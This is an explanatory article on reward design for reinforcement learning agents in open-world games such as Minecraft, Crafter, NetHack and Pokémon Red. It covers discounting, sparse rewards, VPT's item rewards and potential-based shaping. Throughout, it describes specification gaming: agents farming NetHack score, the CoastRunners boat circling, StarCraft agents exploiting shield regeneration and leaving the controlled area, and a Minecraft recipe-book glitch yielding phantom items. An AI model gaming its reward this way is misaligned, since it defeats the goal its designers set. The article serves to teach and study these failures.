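# Reward design and specification gaming in open-world games

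## How reinforcement learning works in an open-world game

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Someone has to design the reward function, which is the rule that produces these rewards. The agent learns whatever behaviour the function rewards, which may differ a good deal from what the designer had in mind. For example, if an agent loses reward whenever a monster hurts it, it may learn to dig a hole and stay there.

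Researchers have long used video games to develop reinforcement learning, because games take few computing resources to run and many of them keep a score that can double as the reward. Open-world games such as Minecraft are harder because the player can go anywhere and attempt many different things, so the designer must first decide what counts as doing well.

### Rewards, returns and episodes

At each step of play, the agent receives an observation, such as the image on the screen, and picks an action, such as a key press or a mouse movement. The game then moves forward a moment and returns a new observation and a reward, which is usually zero. In OpenAI's Minecraft experiments for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), each step lasted a twentieth of a second. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In most current work, the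 policy is a neural network. Without earlier training, the agent starts out pressing buttons more or less at random. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

A single reward says little about the action just before it, since it may be the fruit of a long series of earlier actions. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

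G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 5. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5, or 5.05. Discounting keeps the sum finite when play could go on forever, and it also determines how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

Small changes in γ can change which choice is best for an agent. If an agent can either take a reward of 1 now or work for 300 steps, only fifteen seconds of Minecraft, to get a reward of 10, its best choice depends on γ. With γ at 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.49 now, so the agent should take the 1. With γ at 0.997, the later reward is worth about 4.1, so the agent should work for it. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, the number of steps over which future rewards still significantly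 affect the agent's choices, at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps in the first case and 333 in the second.

An episode is one run of the game, which ends when the agent's character dies, when it succeeds, or when a time limit runs out. Death and time-outs are easy to confuse because the game resets after both, but Pardo and colleagues showed that confusing them harms learning. Many algorithms estimate the return to expect from each state of the game. After every step, they update this estimate by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state. A death leaves no next state, so the future is worth zero, whereas the game would have continued after a time-out. Suppose an agent is sitting safely in a shelter with an expected return of 5 when time runs out. If the training program treats this as a death, it records the shelter's value as 0. With a discount factor of 0.99,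 it should have recorded 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. The shelter is then recorded with a high value in some episodes and zero in others, and the estimate settles on an inaccurate average.

The fix is to keep counting the estimated future reward when an episode times out, and to drop it only at a real ending. With this fix, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of just 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the time limit really is part of the task, the agent should instead see how much time remains. Robots that could see the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward in the last moments to gain distance, and then fell over. That is excellent play if only the final distance counts, but an agent may drop all caution near the end of an episode, which is a problem for a designer who wants a character to keep surviving.

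### Four open-world games

"Open-world" has no exact definition, but the games called open-world share some features that make rewards hard to design. They offer many possible goals. They have either no winning condition or one too remote to use in training. Most things worth doing also require the player to do a long chain of other things first.

Minecraft is set in a randomly generated three-dimensional world of blocks. Players dig up materials, craft tools, build whatever they like and, in the survival mode that most researchers use, try to stay alive. Researchers often study the sequence of steps needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The player turns logs into planks and sticks, uses these to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and mines stone to make a stone pickaxe. With the stone pickaxe, the player can mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, and make the iron pickaxe needed to mine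 diamonds. Baker and colleagues found that the whole sequence usually takes a proficient human more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

Defeating the Ender Dragon is the closest thing Minecraft has to an ending. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four of Google DeepMind's language-model agents did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, dying 605 times. The agents started from a one-line instruction and wrote programs to control their characters, so the run used no reward function for the game. Agents that learn from reward alone are still far from defeating the dragon.

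Minecraft is also slow to run and awkward to modify. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, therefore introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on it. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells. The player has 17 actions, must keep up its food, water and rest, and can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Each achievement earns a reward of 1 the first time it is unlocked in an episode. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a suite of research tools for the game, compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which computer vision researchers test ideas before scaling them up. With enough practice, agents that learn from scratch can do well in games of this kind. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*,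 trained an agent on Craftax, a more elaborate relative of Crafter, and reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps.

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a turn-based dungeon game that draws its world in text characters. Unlike Minecraft, it has a clear goal. The player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, and escape through five very hard final levels to offer it to a god, which players call ascending. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a testbed for reinforcement learning in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. They proposed calling it solved when an agent could ascend ten times in a row with random characters, which they thought was out of reach for the foreseeable future. That may still be some way off, but *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how the language model GPT-6 Astra ascended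 once, on its third attempt, in September 2026, through software it had written for itself. As in the Minecraft run, a language model succeeded by drawing on what it already knew about the game.

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player walks around a grid of towns, caves and forests, collects creatures, and fights turn-based battles, including a series against "gym leaders" who award badges. If every creature in the party faints, the player reappears at the last healing centre visited, so there is no death to end an episode. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a budget of 10,240 steps per episode, plus 2,048 more for each story event it completes. The agent got through roughly the first fifth of the game. Training remains fragile. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) limits its targets to leaving the house, reaching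 the tall grass and winning the first battle, and adds mechanisms to stop agents from repeating the same few actions or repeatedly opening menus.

### Why a reward for the final goal alone teaches nothing

For a game with a known ending, the simplest reward function gives 1 for reaching the ending and 0 for everything else. This is the extreme case of a sparse reward, one given only for rare achievements. It matches the intended goal exactly, but training fails if the agent never reaches the ending. The algorithm makes an action more likely when it led to a better return than usual, so if every episode returns zero, it has no basis for favoring one action over another.

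An agent in an open-world game can be very unlikely to find a reward by chance. Baker and colleagues give a figure for about the easiest task in Minecraft, gathering one log while already standing in front of a tree. The log is the first item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. With ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, gathering it takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacks on half of all steps has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of success, or about one in a billion billion. At 20 actions a second, it would need about 3.7 billion years of play, on average, to get its first log.

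The experimental results were consistent with the arithmetic. Even with a reward for each item along the chain, and not just for the final goal, a policy that started from random settings earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. The agents that made progress had first learned to imitate videos of human play.

Discounting adds a second obstacle, which would remain even if the agent sometimes reached the goal. Pleines and colleagues encountered it when they let their agent choose its first creature. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, the first gym leader, but the agent consistently took Charmander because it stands one step closer. Completing an event earned a reward of 2, and the discount factor was 0.997, so one step of delay reduced the reward's value by about 0.006. Beating Brock also earned 2, but it was more than 3,000 steps away, which discounted its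 value to less than 0.0003. By this calculation, the loss from one extra step was more than twenty times the value of beating Brock.

Researchers usually respond by rewarding something that happens earlier and more often. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can easily detect an ascension in NetHack, but that ascensions are too rare to train on. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's own score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, picks up gold or descends to a new level. This gives the agent something to learn from, but the agent is then learning to raise its score rather than to ascend. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

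### Specification gaming and failure to learn

The NetHack agents are an instance of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute it to the description of the task, not to the learning algorithm, which has worked correctly. Better algorithms can therefore make the problem worse. A weak agent may never find an intricate loophole and so may do roughly what the designer intended, while a stronger one trained on the same reward function finds it.

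Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face. The best-known case from a game is CoastRunners, a boat race in which the agent circled a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the course.

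In the second kind, the reward may be sensible, but the environment allows something the designer never considered. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers were training agents to command small groups of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, but when the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had left the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently on their behalf.

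The distinction is useful mainly because it shows whether to fix the reward or the game, but it isn't sharp. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. If they had instead subtracted reward for crossing the boundary, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behaviour under flawed rewards.

An agent that fails to learn can look much like one that games its reward when watched on screen. Pleines and colleagues trained one version of their Pokémon agent without any reward for visiting new places. It hardly left its home town and saw 35 map locations on average, against 4,275 for the standard agent. The NetHack agents also stayed close to where they began, but they earned high scores by staying, while this Pokémon agent earned very little. It could still earn a reward for every story event, yet it completed about 13 of them,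 against 52 for the standard agent. A far better policy therefore existed under its own reward function, and training did not find it.

When an agent does something useless, the first thing to check is whether good play would earn a higher return under the same reward function. If it would, the agent has failed to learn, and it may need more practice, more frequent rewards or help with exploring. If the useless behaviour earns at least as much, further training will only strengthen it.

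## Turning a goal into rewarded events

A reward for the final goal alone gives the agent nothing to learn from, so designers usually also reward events that lead towards the goal. They have to decide which events to reward and how much, and the program must be able to detect each event reliably. OpenAI's VPT agent from 2022 is no longer the strongest Minecraft agent, but it is a useful example because Baker and colleagues published the whole reward function and their reasons for it.

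### Working backward from a diamond pickaxe

The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new Minecraft world. OpenAI said in its announcement that it made the task tractable by rewarding every item in the sequence leading to the pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues drew up the list by working backward from the diamond pickaxe. It takes three diamonds and two sticks, so they added both items. Mining diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, so they added that too, and so on down to logs. They worked out a rough quantity for each item the same way. For instance, a stone pickaxe uses 3 blocks of cobblestone and a furnace uses 8, so the agent could earn reward for up to 11 blocks.

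They then added rewards for items that are useful but not strictly necessary. Coal is a fuel for smelting iron and an ingredient of torches, which improve visibility and stop enemies from appearing nearby. Five logs are enough to craft everything on the list, but the agent could earn reward for eight so that it would have some to spare. These additions reflected what a human player would find useful, but the trained agent rarely gathered the extra logs, burned coal as fuel, or placed its torches. It earned reward for having torches and nothing more for placing them.

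To set the amounts, Baker and colleagues sorted the items into four tiers, roughly by how late in the game a player gets them. Wooden and stone items have a base reward of 1, items that require coal 2, items that require iron 4, and diamond items 8. Each single item earns the base reward divided by the rewarded quantity. For example, three pieces of iron ore share a base reward of 4, so each piece earns 4/3.

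| Item | Base reward | Quantity rewarded | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1 | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 1 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1 | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 2 | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
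| Iron ore | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | 8 | no limit (3 used for the division) | 8/3 | 8 for the first three |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit (1 used for the division) | 8 | 8 for the first |

An agent that collects everything on the list, up to and including its first diamond pickaxe, earns 8 points for the wooden and stone items, 4 for coal and torches, 12 for the iron items and 16 for the diamond items, for a total of 40.

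Without the division, each plank would earn the full base reward of 1, so 20 planks would earn 20 points, against 1 point for a crafting table. Baker and colleagues expected that an agent rewarded this way might concentrate on planks and neglect the table. Further up the list, 16 torches at 2 points each would earn 32 points, four times the reward for the diamond pickaxe.

The tiers probably matter less than they appear to. VPT's discount factor was 0.999, so a reward loses about 0.1% of its value for every step of delay. Multiplying a reward by 8 offsets about 2,080 steps of delay, or less than two minutes of play. Human players often need more than 10,000 steps to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. After a 10,000-step delay, the 8/3 points for a diamond are worth only about 0.0001 points when the agent finishes the iron pickaxe. Baker and colleagues ran some early experiments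 without tiers, in which every item had a base reward of 1, but those runs also used other training settings, so they do not show how much the tiers helped.

The best version of the agent reached a reward of about 25, making an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, collecting a diamond in almost 20%, and making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The agent thus matched or beat people at everything up to diamonds but was much worse at the final step. The total reward does not show this difference, since everything up to the iron pickaxe already adds up to 24 points. The success rate for each item is therefore needed alongside the total to judge a reward function of this kind.

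### When the quickest reward makes the next one harder

Even with 15 kinds of item on the list, an agent could go thousands of steps without earning a reward. Baker and colleagues also call the reward function "deceptive" in places, because the most efficient way to get one item can make the next much harder to get.

In their example, once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down. But the agent needs a crafting table to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe, and it has left its table at the top of the hole. A better plan is to spend a few seconds breaking the table and picking it up before digging, but those seconds earn no reward.

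Good play would earn a higher return under the same reward function, so this is a failure to learn rather than specification gaming. The stone pickaxe is worth as much as all 11 blocks of cobblestone, and the iron and diamond items come after it. But the agent finds the cobblestone reward first, and it can get into the habit of immediately digging before it has ever made a stone pickaxe.

If picking up the crafting table earned a reward with no cap, the agent could collect it repeatedly by putting the table down and picking it up again. Baker and colleagues relied instead on an initial policy that imitates people, who seldom abandon a tool they are about to need. Their final agent learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier.

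### The recipe-book glitch

A more instructive failure came from the way the program detected that the agent had obtained an item. Dharna and colleagues trace it to a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book, a menu in which the player clicks on an item to have its ingredients laid out in the crafting grid. The agent exploited it as follows:

1. It clicked on an item in the recipe book, such as a crafting table.
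2. It closed the inventory before the ingredients had appeared in the crafting grid.
3. The item appeared in the inventory anyway, although the agent had spent no materials and the game had registered no crafting.
4. The reward function detected the item in the inventory and paid the reward.

The agent could not use an item obtained in this way. It could not make a wooden pickaxe with a phantom crafting table, so an agent that relied on the glitch could not reach most of the list.

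The researchers suspected that this was the main reason for the poor results when they began reinforcement learning directly from the VPT foundation model, the version trained to imitate a broad range of Minecraft videos. Published accounts differ on how poor those results were. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for making a pickaxe, but in the original paper's results it mined iron ore and made furnaces, then got stuck at smelting iron. Mining iron ore requires a working stone pickaxe, so the glitch cannot have replaced all real crafting in that run. Baker and colleagues instead attributed the failure at smelting to the foundation model being very unlikely to smelt iron to begin with, even when it had the right materials.

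The glitch did not trap agents that started from the "early-game" model. Before reinforcement learning, this model was trained further on videos of people's first minutes in a new world, when players almost always make a crafting table and some simple tools. It made about 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, so it was more likely to craft things properly.

A phantom table earns 1 point, the same as a real one. But logs, planks, sticks and the table account for only 4 of the 40 points, and almost all of the other 36 require a working table. Fortunately, this makes the glitch a bad way to earn reward once an agent has enough experience of what a real table makes possible. In CoastRunners, the boat race described earlier, circling the lagoon earned more than finishing the course, so getting better at racing would not have led the agent to stop circling.

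Designers should therefore check how the program detects an event, as well as whether it is the right event to reward. "The agent crafted a table" and "there is a table in the agent's inventory" are nearly interchangeable in ordinary human play. In this case, the game's own record of crafting would have been a better test, because the glitch did not count as a crafting event. A designer could also require the ingredients to disappear when the item arrives.

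An agent can also get a genuine item without using the skill the reward was meant to teach. The VPT agent that began training with random settings sometimes earned the reward for sticks by breaking leaves, which requires neither logs nor planks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) found that a version of VPT trained only by imitation occasionally collected stone and iron with no real ability to mine them. It took them from chests or picked them up after a creeper, one of Minecraft's monsters, exploded. This is acceptable if the goal is just to have the iron, but if the goal is to teach mining, the program should check that the agent broke the block itself.

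### Paying once or paying every time

For each rewarded event, designers must decide how many times the agent can earn the reward, and VPT's caps are one answer. Rewarding every occurrence is simple, but it encourages the agent to repeat the event instead of moving on. Dharna and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the regenerating shields that protect some of them. The agents learned to delay killing an enemy, let its shield recover, and then damage it again.

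One way to prevent this is to reward each kind of event only once per episode. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict how a game will unfold and practises on its own predictions. Their Minecraft reward function had 12 milestones, each an item on the way to a diamond. The agent earned a reward of 1 for the first item of each kind and nothing for later copies. The only other term in the reward function was a small one for health. The agent still had to gather several of some items to craft the next one, but it had to work this out from later rewards.

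Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 without any human data, and every agent discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. VPT's reinforcement learning took about 230,000 hours of play, in addition to the videos. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DreamerV3's simplified controls made it easier to break blocks. Still, the result shows that an agent can reach diamonds without tiers or fractional rewards. The other algorithms they compared got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond, so the learning algorithm evidently made a large difference too.

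Crafter also rewards each of its 22 achievements only once per episode and includes a small health term. Some achievements, such as drinking water, can be earned independently, while others form long chains, such as the one that leads to a diamond.

Paying the same amount for everything has a drawback, which Hafner points out. An agent of limited ability can increase its reward by perfecting the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones. For this reason Crafter also gives each agent a score, which plays no part in training:

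S = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i, and the sum runs over all 22 achievements. The logarithm gives more weight to first successes. Going from never collecting a diamond to collecting one in 1% of episodes adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum, while going from 90% to 95% on collecting wood adds only about 0.05. The improvement on wood adds more to average reward, at 0.05 points per episode compared with 0.01 for the diamonds.

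The two measures can therefore rank agents differently. Hafner's tests included the algorithms Rainbow and PPO. Rainbow had an average return of 5.0 and a score of 4.3%, while PPO had a return of 4.2 and a score of 4.6%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is better. Human experts were far ahead on both measures, with a return of 14.3 and a score of 50.5%. VPT's tiers address the same concern, but they require the designer to know in advance which items are hard to get, whereas Crafter's score bases difficulty on the agent's own results.

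Once-only rewards also depend on what has already happened in the episode. The first log is worth 1 point and the second is worth nothing, although the two trees may look identical on the screen. The agent needs memory or some visible sign, such as its inventory, to tell these situations apart.

Rewarding the same event repeatedly is reasonable when the designer wants more of it and each reward requires new work. Baker and colleagues left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped because they wanted the agent to keep making them. Each further pickaxe, together with its three diamonds, earned another 16 points. However, without a cap, a detection error can produce more unearned reward. The cap on crafting tables meant that a phantom one could earn only 1 point per episode. If the glitch had worked for diamond pickaxes, the agent could have collected 8 points each time it used it.

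### Rewards in the agents of 2025 and 2026

Some recent agents get one task at a time and a reward only for succeeding at it, so their designers don't have to weigh items against each other.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025 as the successor to DreamerV3, has 20 such tasks, each rewarded only on success. It trained without playing the real game. The researchers took the rewards from events recorded during 2,541 hours of human play, and the agent's network learned to predict them. The agent could then practise in a learned simulation of Minecraft, where it received predicted rewards. In tests in the real game, a fixed series of task prompts guided it towards diamonds. Over 1,000 one-hour episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%.

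Dreamer 4's training rule also uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. A task with large rewards therefore cannot crowd out the others, which is the problem VPT's division was meant to prevent. The designer still has to know the correct order, but now specifies it in the list of prompts instead of the reward function.

*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler reward function. A run earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not. An automatic checker detects completion from changes in the inventory and defeated creatures. The agent is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. It first learned from 3 million examples based on human play, then practised eight short tasks by reinforcement learning: mining diorite, mining a birch log, crafting a furnace, crafting an iron pickaxe, cooking a porkchop, smelting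 gold, and killing two kinds of monster.

GROW then spreads this single reward over all the actions in the run:

rₜ = γ^(H − t) × R

R is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, H is the number of steps in the run, and t is the step at which the agent took the action. In a successful run, the last action gets a value of 1, and with γ at 0.995, an action 100 steps earlier gets about 0.61. All actions in a failed run get 0. The program compares each action's value with the average over a group of runs of the same task, and training makes the above-average actions more likely.

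With γ at 0.9, an action 100 steps before a success gets less than 0.00003, practically the same as an action in a failed run. Training then discourages useful early actions along with useless ones. Lowering γ from 0.995 to 0.9 cut the success rate from 68.4% to 34.9% on crafting and smelting tasks, but only from 49.0% to 45.1% on combat tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested the agent on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. It succeeded 59.6% of the time at finding and mining blocks, 68.4% at crafting and smelting, and 49.0% at combat. The best earlier agents in their comparison had reached 50.4%, 39.1% and 39.2%. Results varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 29 to 37 percentage points. Most of the tasks had played no part in the reinforcement learning, yet the agent improved on these as well:

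| Type of task | Practised tasks, before | Practised tasks, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 35.0% | 90.0% | 41.9% | 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting | 10.0% | 92.5% | 21.3% | 68.2% |
| Combat | 45.0% | 85.0% | 19.8% | 47.5% |

The "before" columns help explain why such a sparse reward was enough. On the practised tasks, the agent already succeeded between 10% and 45% of the time when reinforcement learning began, so it had successes to learn from. The tasks were also short, averaging 128 to 248 steps, whereas a proficient human takes about 24,000 to get a diamond pickaxe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent mainly performs single tasks of this kind and has no memory for longer ones. Anyone who adopts their reward function for a larger goal still has to break that goal into tasks and order them. The checker also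 needs close inspection, because VPT's reward function mistakenly rewarded phantom items in the inventory.

An agent can also learn without rewards. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent built around a video model trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft footage. At each moment, the video model generates the next few frames as an expert player might see them. A second model chooses the key presses and mouse movements that should produce those frames. This second model learns by trying actions in the game and observing the results. Mirror was the first agent to obtain an iron pickaxe through its own practice with neither rewards nor recordings of human actions. Another version learned from recorded human actions without practising in the game, and obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4.

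With Mirror, the designer specifies the goal by choosing videos, so there are no item rewards for the agent to farm. But the method requires footage of people doing the task, and its training doesn't favour play that is better than the video model predicts. A reward function is still the more direct tool for a designer who wants an agent to outperform its examples or do something nobody has filmed.

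## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy

Even with a reward for every item, an agent can go a long time without earning anything, for example while it searches for a tree to get its first log. Designers often fill such gaps with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress. This can speed up learning, but carelessly chosen rewards can make some other behaviour more rewarding than reaching the goal.

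### A reward for walking towards a tree

Suppose an agent starts five steps from a tree. It earns 10 for reaching the tree, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. To guide the agent, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the tree and gives nothing for a step away.

An agent that walks straight to the tree earns a discounted return of 14.51, with 4.90 from the five shaping rewards and 9.61 from the tree. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted return of 50.25, so pacing is much better than reaching the tree. The designer could increase the tree's reward, but it would have to exceed about 49 before finishing was the better choice, or about 499 with a discount factor of 0.999.

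Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent kept circling near its starting point, 20 to 50 metres out. Their explanation, quoted by Klassen (2016) in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, was that the agent earned a reward for heading towards the goal but lost nothing for heading away.

An obvious fix is to subtract 1 for each step away. In the tree example, this cuts the return from pacing to about 0.50. That works here, but a designer would want to know when it works in general, including for measures of progress other than distance.

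### The potential-based form

Klassen's lecture shares its title with the paper it explains, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general answer. The designer first assigns each state of the game a score, called its potential and written Φ (phi), which is a rough guess at how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the following shaping reward on top of the original one:

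F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. Roughly, the agent earns reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls.

To see why this is safe, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the terms for s₂, s₃ and every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only two terms remain:

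γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Likewise, in any later state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every available action by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

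Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further facts about the game, no other way of adding rewards for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other shaping rules may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to examine that game to know.

In the tree example, a natural potential is minus the distance to the tree, so it starts at −5 and reaches 0 at the tree. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5, or 1.04. Stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4, or −0.95. The returns are now as follows:

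| Behaviour | No shaping | +1 for each step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the tree | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Pace back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 5 to every row. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that going round in a loop can still earn some shaping reward. The pacing agent earns slightly more than it loses on each lap, and standing still earns 0.05 per step. The theorem guarantees that neither behaviour ends up with more shaping reward than walking to the tree.

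The potential can be more complex than a distance. In one example from Klassen's lecture, the agent must pick up numbered flags on a grid in order, and the potential rises as it collects them. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of states visited. Someone designing rewards for Minecraft could therefore raise the potential the first time the agent obtains each item on the way to a diamond, and not lower it when the agent uses the item up.

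The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee still holds if the program uses the current potential for the state the agent leaves and the updated potential for the state it enters. The program has to apply this pairing consistently, which requires care when an algorithm stores experience and learns from it again later.

### When the episode ends

The derivation was for an endless run, but most training episodes end. If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to end the episode.

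*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings from a state with a potential of 0. The first ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better under the original rewards. After shaping with a discount factor γ, however, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. With γ at 0.99, that is 990 against 109.9, so an agent maximizing the shaped rewards would choose the wrong ending. The same is true for any γ above about 0.1.

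This could easily happen in Minecraft. Suppose the potential is high near diamonds that have lava beside them. If the program gives the agent's final state its ordinary potential, an agent that jumps into the lava keeps the shaping reward it earned by approaching. It may even do better by dying at once than by surviving, since the leftover term shrinks with each step.

The solution is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. The agent then loses what it gained from approaching, and the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) again. Withholding the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, isn't enough because the agent would still keep what it earned on previous steps.

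Grześ applies the same rule to time limits, which is correct if the program treats running out of time as a real ending. Pardo and colleagues recommend that the program instead keep counting the estimated future reward when time runs out. In that case, the last state should keep its ordinary potential. The estimate already includes the shaping still to come, so the shaping terms would no longer cancel if the potential were set to zero.

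*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of the zero rule in a game where the only reward is for reaching the goal. All episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. In the tree example, an agent that dies one step from the tree and an agent that dies after wandering off both finish with 5. The paper therefore leaves the final potentials as they are, deliberately giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

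### What shaping cannot do

Potential-based shaping helps even though near misses have the same return as complete failures, because many algorithms update their estimates after every step. Early in training, those estimates contain little information, so a reward of 1.04 for approaching the tree and −0.95 for retreating helps the agent choose between them. An algorithm that learns only from complete returns gets no help from shaping before it first reaches the goal, because the shaping rewards from any state onwards add up to the same total whichever action it takes.

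*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for algorithms that keep a table of estimated values, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on behaviour as leaving the rewards alone and adding the state's potential to each initial estimate. The potentials act as a first guess at how valuable each state is, and the agent corrects that guess through experience.

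A misleading potential can slow learning. Suppose the tree is across a ravine and the only bridge is some way off. A potential based on straight-line distance rewards the agent for walking to the edge of the ravine and penalizes it for then heading towards the bridge. By the theorem, crossing the bridge is still the best policy, but the agent may need a great deal of practice to learn it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any potential, even a completely wrong one. The guarantee therefore can't be used to judge whether a given potential is useful.

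The ideal potential would be the best return the agent can achieve from each state. The best actions would earn zero on average and any worse action would earn less, so the agent would hardly need to look ahead. But the designer would have to solve the game to know those returns.

Even this ideal potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from corner to corner. The agent quickly learned a good route when all its estimates started at 0, but failed to learn one within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. With estimates of 1, every untried action looks better than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all, often several times. With estimates of −1, the first action it tries may look better than the alternatives,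 and it tends to stick with that action.

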